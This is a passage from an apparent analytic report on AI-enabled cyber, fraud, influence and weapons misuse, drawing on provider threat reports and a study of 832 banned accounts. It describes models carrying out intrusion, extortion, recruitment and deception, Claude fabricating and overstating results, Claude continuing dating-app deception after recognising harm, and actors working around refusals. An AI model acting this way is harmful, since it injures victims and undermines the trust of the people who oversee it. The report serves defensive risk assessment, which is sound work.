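| Mai and colleagues | None; scores each response in six stages | Advice and materials | Experts' judgement of web search |
| Heiding and Lermen | Writing and first contact | A click | None |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | Target research, writing and first contact | A click | Emails by human experts, and control emails |
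| Gressel and colleagues | Building trust and making a request | An installed app | Human partners |
| Squire | None; one conversation | A simulated payment | None |
| AISI, on Zero Energy | Several steps of an intrusion | Control of the research systems | None |

None of these tests combines harm domains. The fraud tests contain no break-in, and the cyber tests end when the model controls the network, before anyone reads the stolen files or contacts the victim. An assessor also can't estimate the odds of a combined campaign by multiplying scores from the two kinds of test, because the models and conditions differed. The models that succeeded on Zero Energy had their safeguards off and were attacking computers. Other models, with their safeguards on, obtained the payments in Squire's test from simulated buyers who were ready to pay.

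A joined test is technically feasible. Researchers could adapt the five-stage trial from the previous section by replacing the volunteer with the model and giving it a cyber range to break into and a simulated manager to negotiate with. They would need to use the same safeguard settings throughout, because a model that breaks into the network might refuse to write the demand. They would also need to check the simulated manager against real negotiators, since one that gives in too easily would make every campaign look profitable.

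The invented company's files should have a known value, so that if the model demanded far too little, the researchers could tell whether it had missed the important files or found them and misread the company's finances. They could also repeat the negotiation with a correct summary of the files to measure how much of the shortfall came from the hand-off between stages.

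## Case reports of intrusion, data theft and extortion

Offenders have already used AI models to take attacks on real victims from break-in to ransom demand, a sequence that none of the tests in the previous section covers. AI providers and security organisations describe such cases in threat intelligence reports, which cover misuse that they observed and attributed to someone.

Four of Anthropic's cases cover most stages of a campaign. The codes that begin with GTG are Anthropic's names for actors that misuse AI.

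| Case | Organisations targeted | Breaches | Speed | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 (GTG-2002) | No total; the offender scanned thousands of remote-access systems | At least 17 organisations "potentially" affected | All 17 within a month | No figure |
| Chinese state group, 2025 (GTG-1002) | About 30 | A handful confirmed | 1–4 hours of AI work in an example break-in | 80–90% of tactical work |
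| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 (GTG-20006) | More than 20 | Email taken from at least eight organisations, plus other thefts | No figure | No figure |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 (GTG-50014) | No total | Several, one of which exposed about 200 customer organisations | About three hours from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems | "Nearly all" in one theft |

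These figures count different things, so an assessor can't compare success rates between rows. The first row counts 17 organisations that the offender may have affected, a looser standard than a confirmed breach. The Russian-linked group's total probably leaves out some organisations that the group only scanned, because it scanned more than two dozen in the Ukrainian government alone.

### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

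Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to attack government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped at every stage. It searched for vulnerable organisations, gave live help during intrusions and disguised malicious software as ordinary programs. It then extracted and sorted the victims' records, analysed their finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

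Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The offender threatened to publish the victims' files and did not encrypt them. Claude also drafted "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

It is unclear how much the offender decided. They gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods and priorities for choosing victims. In August 2025, Anthropic stressed that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described people as "very much in the loop" in this operation. Both descriptions could be true if Claude proposed each step and the offender approved it, but judging those proposals would have taken more skill than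 simply accepting them.

Seventeen victims in a month is far more than the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues would predict. In that model, a group of ten people without AI succeeds about once a month, or 1.3 times a month if it skips encryption. The simulated experts expected even the most capable AI to increase the number of attempts by only a quarter. This case suggests the simulated experts underestimated how much AI can increase one person's output. The evidence is weak because the victims differed from those in the model, some of the 17 may have lost nothing, and nobody knows how many organisations this person could have attacked without AI.

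### The campaign attributed to a Chinese state group

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets, and Claude then surveyed several at once, found and tested weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

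Anthropic gives two examples of how people and Claude divided the work. In one, Claude worked on a break-in for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving it. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and analysing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Human time was at most about 14% of the total in both examples.

The overall figure of 80–90% is harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated it from the speed, volume and pattern of activity. If people still did 10–20% of the work that an all-human team would have needed, Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to five to ten times. But an agent may run many scans that a skilled person would skip, which increases its share of the activity without saving any labour. The percentage also doesn't show who handled the hardest stage.

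Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time AI had saved. Any mistake they missed could have spoiled a later stage.

Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are probably a smaller obstacle now, since newer models have completed every run on AISI's hardened cyber range. Anthropic describes no similar fabrications in the other three cases, though some may have gone unreported.

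### Russian-linked espionage

Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 mainly targeted governments, military bodies, diplomats and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The group used AI to research targets, set up and send deceptive emails, run commands inside victims' systems, keep access to their accounts, and extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data. If a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Some jobs that renewed access and collected files ran automatically on a schedule. A person still made each targeting decision, and the operators otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

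The eight organisations that lost email included a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. The group separately broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers.

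Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because an attacker can now replace a detected tool faster than defenders can respond. It qualifies this claim with "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how long the group took to rebuild its tools with or without AI. The case is good evidence of automation at many stages, but it doesn't measure how much difference the automation made.

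### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. The suspected affiliates used different tools but followed a similar pattern. One French-speaking operator ran a system that searched 1.8 million phone apps for exposed passwords and access keys. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to this operator began with stolen credentials from that system or a second source.

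Once inside, the affiliates often gave an AI agent a general goal and let it explore, write its own scripts and keep trying until it finished. The affiliates did not always understand the systems they were stealing from. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did almost all of this work. People still set the goals and ran the business, which included a shop for stolen payment cards.

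The affiliates' results in three cases ranged from confirmed theft to unproven claims, so counting all three as large data thefts would overstate what they achieved. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it publicly to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic does not say how many they copied. They also claimed they could control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes.

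### What linking the stages added

In several of these cases, the attackers used what they had stolen to help with the next theft. The Russian-linked group broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest wifi. It combined guest records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, at the victim's expense, to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

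This kind of link is hard to represent by simply multiplying the stages together. The theft from the software provider needed one successful break-in but exposed about 200 organisations. An assessor should record one breach, because counting 200 successes would exaggerate how often the affiliate could break into a company. The other organisations should be included in the term for harm per success, which would otherwise leave out most of the harm.

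In the extortion case, the stolen files informed the ransom demand. An offender who reads a victim's accounts can ask for an amount the victim could pay. In the ransomware model, larger ransoms added little to total harm because recovery was the main cost. Recovery probably costs less when the offender encrypts nothing, so a better-judged demand would matter more in the extortion case.

In the Chinese state group's campaign, Claude also kept records between sessions of the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. Operators could then resume an attack days later without reconstructing the earlier work. The group also appears to have passed some of its access to other teams for longer operations.

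Anthropic found a similar arrangement in GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, and the results of each survey added targets to the next. Some of its collection and research continued while its members were away. These records reduce the human work at each hand-off, which matters most in long campaigns with many interruptions.

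Criminals were using one victim's passwords to reach another long before they had AI. Anthropic acknowledges this, and credits AI with making unfamiliar systems much easier to understand. That would explain how one person could exploit hundreds of customers' accounts after a single break-in, when previously they might have run out of time or expertise. This is plausible, but Anthropic has no comparison with similar break-ins by the same people before they used AI.

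### What Google and Microsoft found

Early in 2026, Google and Microsoft mostly saw AI make attackers more productive at separate tasks. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI sped up research on targets, deceptive messages and malware development, but had not given state hackers any breakthrough capability. One Chinese group, UNC795, relied on Google's Gemini several days a week, throughout its attacks. It mainly asked for help with code, research and technical tools, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create prohibited capabilities. UNC795's use of Gemini was compound misuse, but people still had to carry the work from one stage to the next.

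Microsoft gave a similar account in March. Most misuse involved producing text, code or media, and people kept control of objectives, targeting and deployment. After a break-in, attackers mainly used AI to help them understand the victim's network. Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, and attributed this to problems with reliability and the risks of running them.

A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Coral Sleet was a partial exception. It used agents for several connected steps, most of them preparation for an attack: creating fake company websites, setting up servers, and testing and deploying malware. In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) still described a person in the loop as typical.

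Google's assessment had changed by the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), which described a move towards "industrial-scale" use, although research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses. A suspected Chinese actor had run agents with lasting memory against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google also found, for the first time, attack code that it believed criminals had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but Google's discovery may have stopped them.

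By September, Google had a clearer example of AI use across several stages of one attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. CyberInsider reports that the attacker was after money and that Google's evidence came from incident investigations, its tracking of known groups and its own platforms. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that all threat actors could now be assumed to use AI "in some capacity", which is a much weaker claim than that they all run integrated campaigns.

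Microsoft (2026), in its *Digital Defense Report*, also saw a change by October. The report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and describes agents as "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) summarises Microsoft's finding that attackers using AI need only minutes for the stages after a break-in. But AI has not replaced the usual ways of breaking in, and Microsoft still lists deceiving people as a heavily used route to initial access.

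The strongest claims of integration came in November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools succeeded on their own but were fast rather than stealthy and left obvious traces. Google said the threat had reached "Stage 5". According to *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), this means that AI carries out several stages of an attack, so the attack is called "autonomous" even though at least one human operator is involved.

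Giving up stealth for speed may be worthwhile for the attacker. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each hour of detecting a quiet intrusion that takes 30 hours. The intrusion would escape detection about 21% of the time. A three-hour intrusion would escape about 51% of the time, even if it left more traces and the hourly chance of detection rose to 20%. This advantage disappears if the defenders also respond automatically within minutes.

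Google and Microsoft found that AI helped attackers with separate tasks in most cases early in the year, and they found integrated attacks in some cases by the autumn. Anthropic had already described an integrated campaign in its August 2025 report on the extortion case. These findings are compatible because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while the other two companies also described ordinary misuse. A few advanced groups could have linked the stages of their campaigns while most attackers were still asking for help with one task at a time.

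### Did AI remove the gap between lone criminals and states?

Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The evidence is strongest for labour. Individual operators handled dozens of victims at once, and Anthropic describes a lone hacktivist who ran a campaign against European political organisations. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

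That judgement is uncertain because ShinyHunters already had a record of large data thefts and its affiliates may have been able to do much of this anyway.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Anthropic says the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws that victims had not fixed. The Chinese state group mostly used freely available tools, though the Russian-linked group had its own malware for computers and phones. A criminal and a state group that both use simple methods on poorly defended organisations may get similar results even if the state group is far more capable, so a fair comparison would need well-defended targets.

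GTG-10007 is better evidence that AI can help with harder technical work. Its members included two undergraduates, one a former intern at a security company. The group used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, work that normally requires specialists. But it confirmed those flaws in its own laboratory, and all its hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China. The case suggests that AI is narrowing the gap with specialists in finding flaws, but it does not show that the group could match an experienced intelligence service against a difficult target.

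States also have advantages that these cases barely test, such as being able to decide which information is worth collecting, wait months for it and pass it to people who know how to use it. In Anthropic's cases, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money or intelligence. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches, so more autonomous operations were not necessarily more harmful.

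Across the four cases, Anthropic gives many figures for stolen data and some for ransom demands, but none for ransoms received. The only income it mentions is rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 that one affiliate claimed to have collected for reporting security flaws to companies they had also broken into and extorted.

Anthropic concludes that AI makes attacks cheaper while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged. If so, criminals should find it worthwhile to attack many organisations that were previously too small or too much trouble. This would greatly increase the number of attacks, even if most criminals still couldn't breach the best-defended targets.

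## Case reports that combine surveillance, propaganda, fraud and weapons work

Harm from surveillance and propaganda is harder to judge than harm from a break-in, which leaves fairly clear evidence such as missing files or a ransom note. An AI provider may see someone prepare every stage of a campaign and never learn whether it fooled or recruited anybody. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several such campaigns that span more than one type of harm.

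### From group chats to recruitment in Syria

An operation that Anthropic calls GTG-14010 tried to recruit people in Syria who could report on ethnic Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The Chinese government regards these units as terrorists. The operator's work matched the priorities of Chinese state security. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor.

The operator first used tools other than Claude to collect messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their connections. It also picked out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude then wrote messages to them in Syrian Arabic, translated their replies as they arrived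 and advised the operator during the conversations. Finally, it formatted the results, probably for an intelligence officer who would take over.

Each stage supplied something the next one needed. If someone mentioned money trouble in a group chat, the operation could use that as the basis for an offer of payment, and it did offer to pay for information. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. AI could find these people, but as Anthropic points out, only someone working with China's domestic security services could use their relatives as leverage.

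The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude translated as well as doing the work of several analysts. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military terms and psychology. This check was weaker than a human expert's would have been, because the same model wrote and reviewed the messages and could miss its own mistakes. The operator had no way to catch them.

Anthropic confirms the surveillance and describes live conversations with targets, but does not report that anyone agreed to inform. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. The uplift depends on who the operator was. A state agency could have assigned an Arabic speaker, so AI would mainly have saved it money and time. A small contractor might not have been able to attempt the recruitment without AI.

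### Impersonating an activist to reach Iranians

Deception also led to new surveillance in GTG-84006, a network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for official media of the MEK's political wing.

The network collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. An AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network then analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people.

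A good profile makes the next conversation more convincing, and the conversation then improves the profile. A simple product of stages does not capture this loop, so an assessor who counted profiling and deception once each would miss part of what AI added.

The network also made videos in which AI-generated people, presented as ordinary Iranians, promoted the programme of the MEK's leader. It spread a fabricated video attacking a member of Iran's former royal family. The impersonation accounts sent a false breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

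AI took over much of the writing and analysis. AI agents kept files of approved sources and banned words, so they could continue producing content without a person directing each session. People still corrected the output, and a committee approved it.

The confirmed harm is that the network deceived the activist's contacts and built files on them. Anthropic could not establish how much genuine engagement the network's public accounts attracted. The greatest danger may be to people inside Iran who shared their political views with someone they thought they knew. The authorities could use the files against them if they obtained copies, though Anthropic reports no case of this.

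### A radio station in the Central African Republic

In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts, posts and graphics for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes On Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). Anthropic linked the operator (GTG-04001) to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russian foreign intelligence is believed to have taken over in late 2023.

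Claude also helped manage the staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It scored journalists' articles and recommended whom to keep or dismiss, so the scores could influence who wrote the next broadcasts. Telegram channels and local news outlets spread the material further.

The operator also kept up-to-date information on opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. These activities served the same political goal as the broadcasts, but Anthropic does not show that the tracking supplied names for the forgeries or stories for the radio. The evidence that the stages strengthened one another is therefore weaker than in the Syrian case. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, which would have created such a link. Claude refused,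 and the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead.

Politology already had the means to run a propaganda campaign. Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* describes how Politology used local media, hidden intermediaries, cash payments and brutal intimidation. In May 2024, at least a year and a half before Anthropic removed the operator's account, Radio Lengo Songo reported the arrest of an "American spy". The man was a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American NGO, and All Eyes On Wagner found that the story was the first in a wave of similar accusations across the region.

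Compared with this baseline, AI mostly replaced writers, editors and personnel staff, but it did not supply the station or its listeners. Anthropic confirms daily broadcasts but gives no evidence that they changed anyone's views, and it does not say what happened to the forged documents.

### How far influence content spread

AI providers describe the reach of such operations with the Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020) argued in *The Breakout Scale* that investigators cannot practically measure changes in belief while an operation is running but can track how its messages move between communities. A message has to reach people before it can change their minds, so the scale measures potential impact.

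OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) use the same scale as Anthropic's report. The table combines the ratings from all three reports.

| Category | How far the message spreads | Operations with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Pro-government posts in Kenya; Chinese-origin posts about American technology policy |
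| 2 | Beyond its first community on one platform, or across several platforms without spreading further | The Iranian opposition network; about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency; an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fake news for rural Bangladesh; Iranian state propaganda bodies; a campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates; a content farm linked to the Russian Rybar network |
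| 4 | Mainstream media | The radio operation in the Central African Republic; two operations that placed articles on Argentine and African news sites |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None |
| 6 | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None |

Anthropic found that most of the influence content drew little or no authentic engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts, but few real readers seem to have responded. The content reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

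OpenAI reported that one prompt in the Rybar case produced seven posts, six of which investigators located on X. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six posts are not a controlled experiment, but they all came from the same prompt, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts. The bottleneck for public propaganda therefore seems to be getting an audience, and a model that writes posts helps mainly with an easier stage.

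Engagement may also have been low because the providers acted early. Anthropic often detects operations during preparation, and it removed several before they could build an audience. These cases therefore can't show how much engagement the same content would have drawn without intervention.

The scale also suits some operations better than others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this point about operations that don't need wide exposure, and proposes also considering individual conversations with AI and how well an operation embeds itself in a community. A recruiter in Syria might need only one informant. The Iranian network has a low rating even though it deceived people in private conversations and compiled files on them. The radio operation has a higher rating partly because the station was already under friendly control, so the operator did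 not have to win over an independent outlet.

### China's "cyber special operations"

The strongest cross-domain case in OpenAI's 2026 reports involves a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to OpenAI, the status reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, including profiling targets, harassing them online, forging documents and impersonating American officials. They also mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with Chinese AI models that the teams ran on their own computers.

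Some tactics produced material that other tactics then used. In one example, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. The user also described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account, but not that the complaints were the reason. Neither tactic needs AI, and American prosecutors had accused Chinese officers of similar harassment in 2023.

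The case is also rare evidence of what an actor does when one model refuses to help. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The actor had enough staff and other tools to continue despite the refusal. This isn't evidence of what the actor could have done without any AI, since one account that posted the campaign's hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

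The campaign against Takaichi had little visible effect. None of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views. In a separate update, the user counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

Harassment can succeed without a large audience, however. The user's reports described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not verify all of these claims but takes them seriously because the targets also faced physical and psychological pressure. ChatGPT mainly edited the reports, so the case is much better evidence of an integrated campaign than of uplift from ChatGPT.

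A smaller Chinese-origin group in OpenAI's June report also combined propaganda with surveillance work. It produced propaganda about tariffs, wrote attacks on dissidents and asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. The group's posts attracted little or no engagement.

### Dating apps staffed by AI

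AI can replace more of the staff in fraud, because fraud often depends on long conversations with many people. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio (GTG-15001) had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and its software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Users bought in-app coins to keep messaging.

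The personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a person could handle one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day. This is a rough baseline, since human staff would probably have sent fewer messages and concentrated on the users most likely to pay.

The studio still hired people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following users on social media. There was roughly one real person for every three AI personas. The studio used AI for most conversations, while these workers made the apps seem genuine when a user might check whether a match was real. A few convincing video calls could therefore support thousands of automated conversations.

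A small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers and screened photos, and a separate image-editing model made pictures for the profiles. No provider could see the whole operation from its own model's work. Even Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, with no sign that users were paying or that the app had told them everyone was human.

Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness. The models in Squire's furniture scam also often identified the fraud but still took the money.

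The confirmed harm is large-scale deception. Anthropic does not say how much users lost, and some of the 25,000 may have paid nothing.

OpenAI describes a scam run from Cambodia that targeted men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators, using ChatGPT and other automation, then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim in a final payment. Information from the conversations could therefore help set the final demand, much as stolen financial records can help set a ransom.

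The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. It considers the targeted advertisements a key reason people responded. Like propagandists, the scammers had to pay to reach people before they could use AI to exploit them.

### Intrusion, extortion and stolen identities

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, combined several of these activities. Anthropic says the criminal had a history of breaking into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. They took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale.

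The criminal then began targeting AI companies. They stole access keys for several AI services from one supplier and used them to continue attacking that supplier and other targets. A follow-on campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

In this case, the criminal used computing power obtained through theft to commit more theft. The criminal chose the targets, and AI agents did the work of a team of security testers, searching for weaknesses in parallel and checking each other's findings.

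The criminal also accumulated verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and captured identity documents and login sessions from people who thought they were completing a normal identity check. This could help with getting accounts in other people's names, one of the hardest parts of fraud. But Anthropic describes the process as relying largely on bots and commercial services, and does not say how much Claude contributed. Although the use of stolen keys in later attacks is well documented, the link between identity fraud and extortion is only a possibility, because Anthropic does not report that the criminal used any of these accounts to receive a ransom.

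Anthropic confirms the theft of data and keys but reports no payment.

### Weapons and the supplies for them

Physical work limits what AI can add to a weapons programme. A group in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic found that the group used Claude instead of software engineers for guidance and control. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code.

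The group field-tested a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the group asked Claude why. AI could therefore shorten the time between a failed test and the next design, though it could not replace the test. Anthropic does not say whether software caused the failure and has no evidence that the group deployed a working weapon.

The group already had hardware and relevant expertise, so the case does not show AI enabling beginners to build a missile. Anthropic's own tests show models improving at simulated weapons engineering, so later models might give such a group more help. Banning the accounts did not remove all of the uplift, because the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A ban had a similarly limited effect in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform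 runs on local AI models, so the ban ended Claude's part in developing it but did not stop its use.

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses, involving dangerous viruses, venoms and toxins. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It says the cases do not show that Claude's help has made a biological threat imminent, but do show significant research linked to states of concern.

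Buying parts for weapons programmes can look like ordinary office work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau (GTG-27006) used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes, draft tender documents and prepare internal briefings. The goods included magnetic sensors, oxygen equipment for aircrews and material for solar cells used in space, all of which have both civilian and military uses. Claude and browser agents also collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender, which a procurement clerk would otherwise have done.

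Each request looked routine, but together they revealed a scheme to get around European trade controls. The emails to suppliers hid who would use the goods, while the briefings to the manager's director stated that direct supply was blocked and that the goods would travel through another country. A reviewer who saw only the emails would have found little to object to.

The manager described one order as already shipped, but Anthropic does not confirm that any restricted goods reached a weapons maker. For some orders, Anthropic could not establish whether the final customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry. The manager also won a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit, so the full set of requests included both possible weapons supplies and ordinary government business.

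## What data on many banned accounts show, and the limits of providers' reports

The last two sections cover cases that AI providers thought worth describing at length, and Anthropic says its own "aren't typical misuse". An assessor can't use them to determine how often offenders use AI late in an attack, or whether offenders who use it for more things are more dangerous, because answering those questions requires data on many accounts.

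### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out banned accounts that had too little detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised each remaining account's activity, identified the attack techniques and matched them to the version of ATT&CK with 14 tactics. This gave 13,873 observations, covering all the tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used AI for 16 techniques. The requirement for detail probably raises that median, because someone banned after two questions about malware leaves little to map.

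Most of the use was preparation for an attack:

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues conclude that offenders seldom use AI for live decisions inside a network. But many offenders never get inside one. If each of four earlier stages stopped half of the offenders who reached it, only 6.25% would reach the fifth, so a figure like 6.5% could arise even if everyone who got that far used AI there. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts before they reached that point.

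The study counts accounts and techniques, not campaigns and stages. According to Anthropic, one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a single account can also be used for several unrelated attacks. Disguising a file and switching off antivirus software are two techniques, but both might belong to one stage. Most accounts with 16 techniques probably used AI at more than one stage, but the study doesn't show how many did so within a single campaign.

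### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES):

ARiES = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30).

Threat covers the actor's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and any outside intelligence about them. Claude grades the skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools. Vulnerability, the second component, measures how far the model could enable the harm requested. It also gives more points for access through agentic tools or directly from other software than for access through a chat window. Impact covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators.

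Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because one missing component can stop it, just as a campaign fails if one necessary stage fails. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that still works when one component is missing or unclear. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces self-spreading attack code while experimenting with a coding agent. If this user scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplication gives zero, while addition gives 50, enough to bring the account to an investigator's attention.

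An additive score can therefore rank accounts by how urgently someone should look at them. Guru and colleagues accept that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It doesn't measure uplift either, because no component represents what the actor could have done without AI. Skill raises the score but often reduces uplift. For example, a state hacker with 33 points for threat, 20 for vulnerability and 27 for impact would score 80, while a beginner with 12, 33 and 20 would score 65. If the hacker would have managed nearly the same attack without Claude and the beginner would have managed nothing, the beginner got more uplift despite the lower score.

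Guru and colleagues overlook this distinction when they describe the high scorers as the actors who "get the most uplift from AI", a claim their data can't support.

### Why counting stages is not enough

The number of techniques for which an account used AI was only weakly related to the account's score. The correlation was 0.27, so a linear relationship with the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in scores.

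Using AI inside a compromised network was a better marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was nearly as good a predictor. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use AI for tasks such as extracting passwords from a compromised machine. Common activities like targeted phishing were about equally frequent among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

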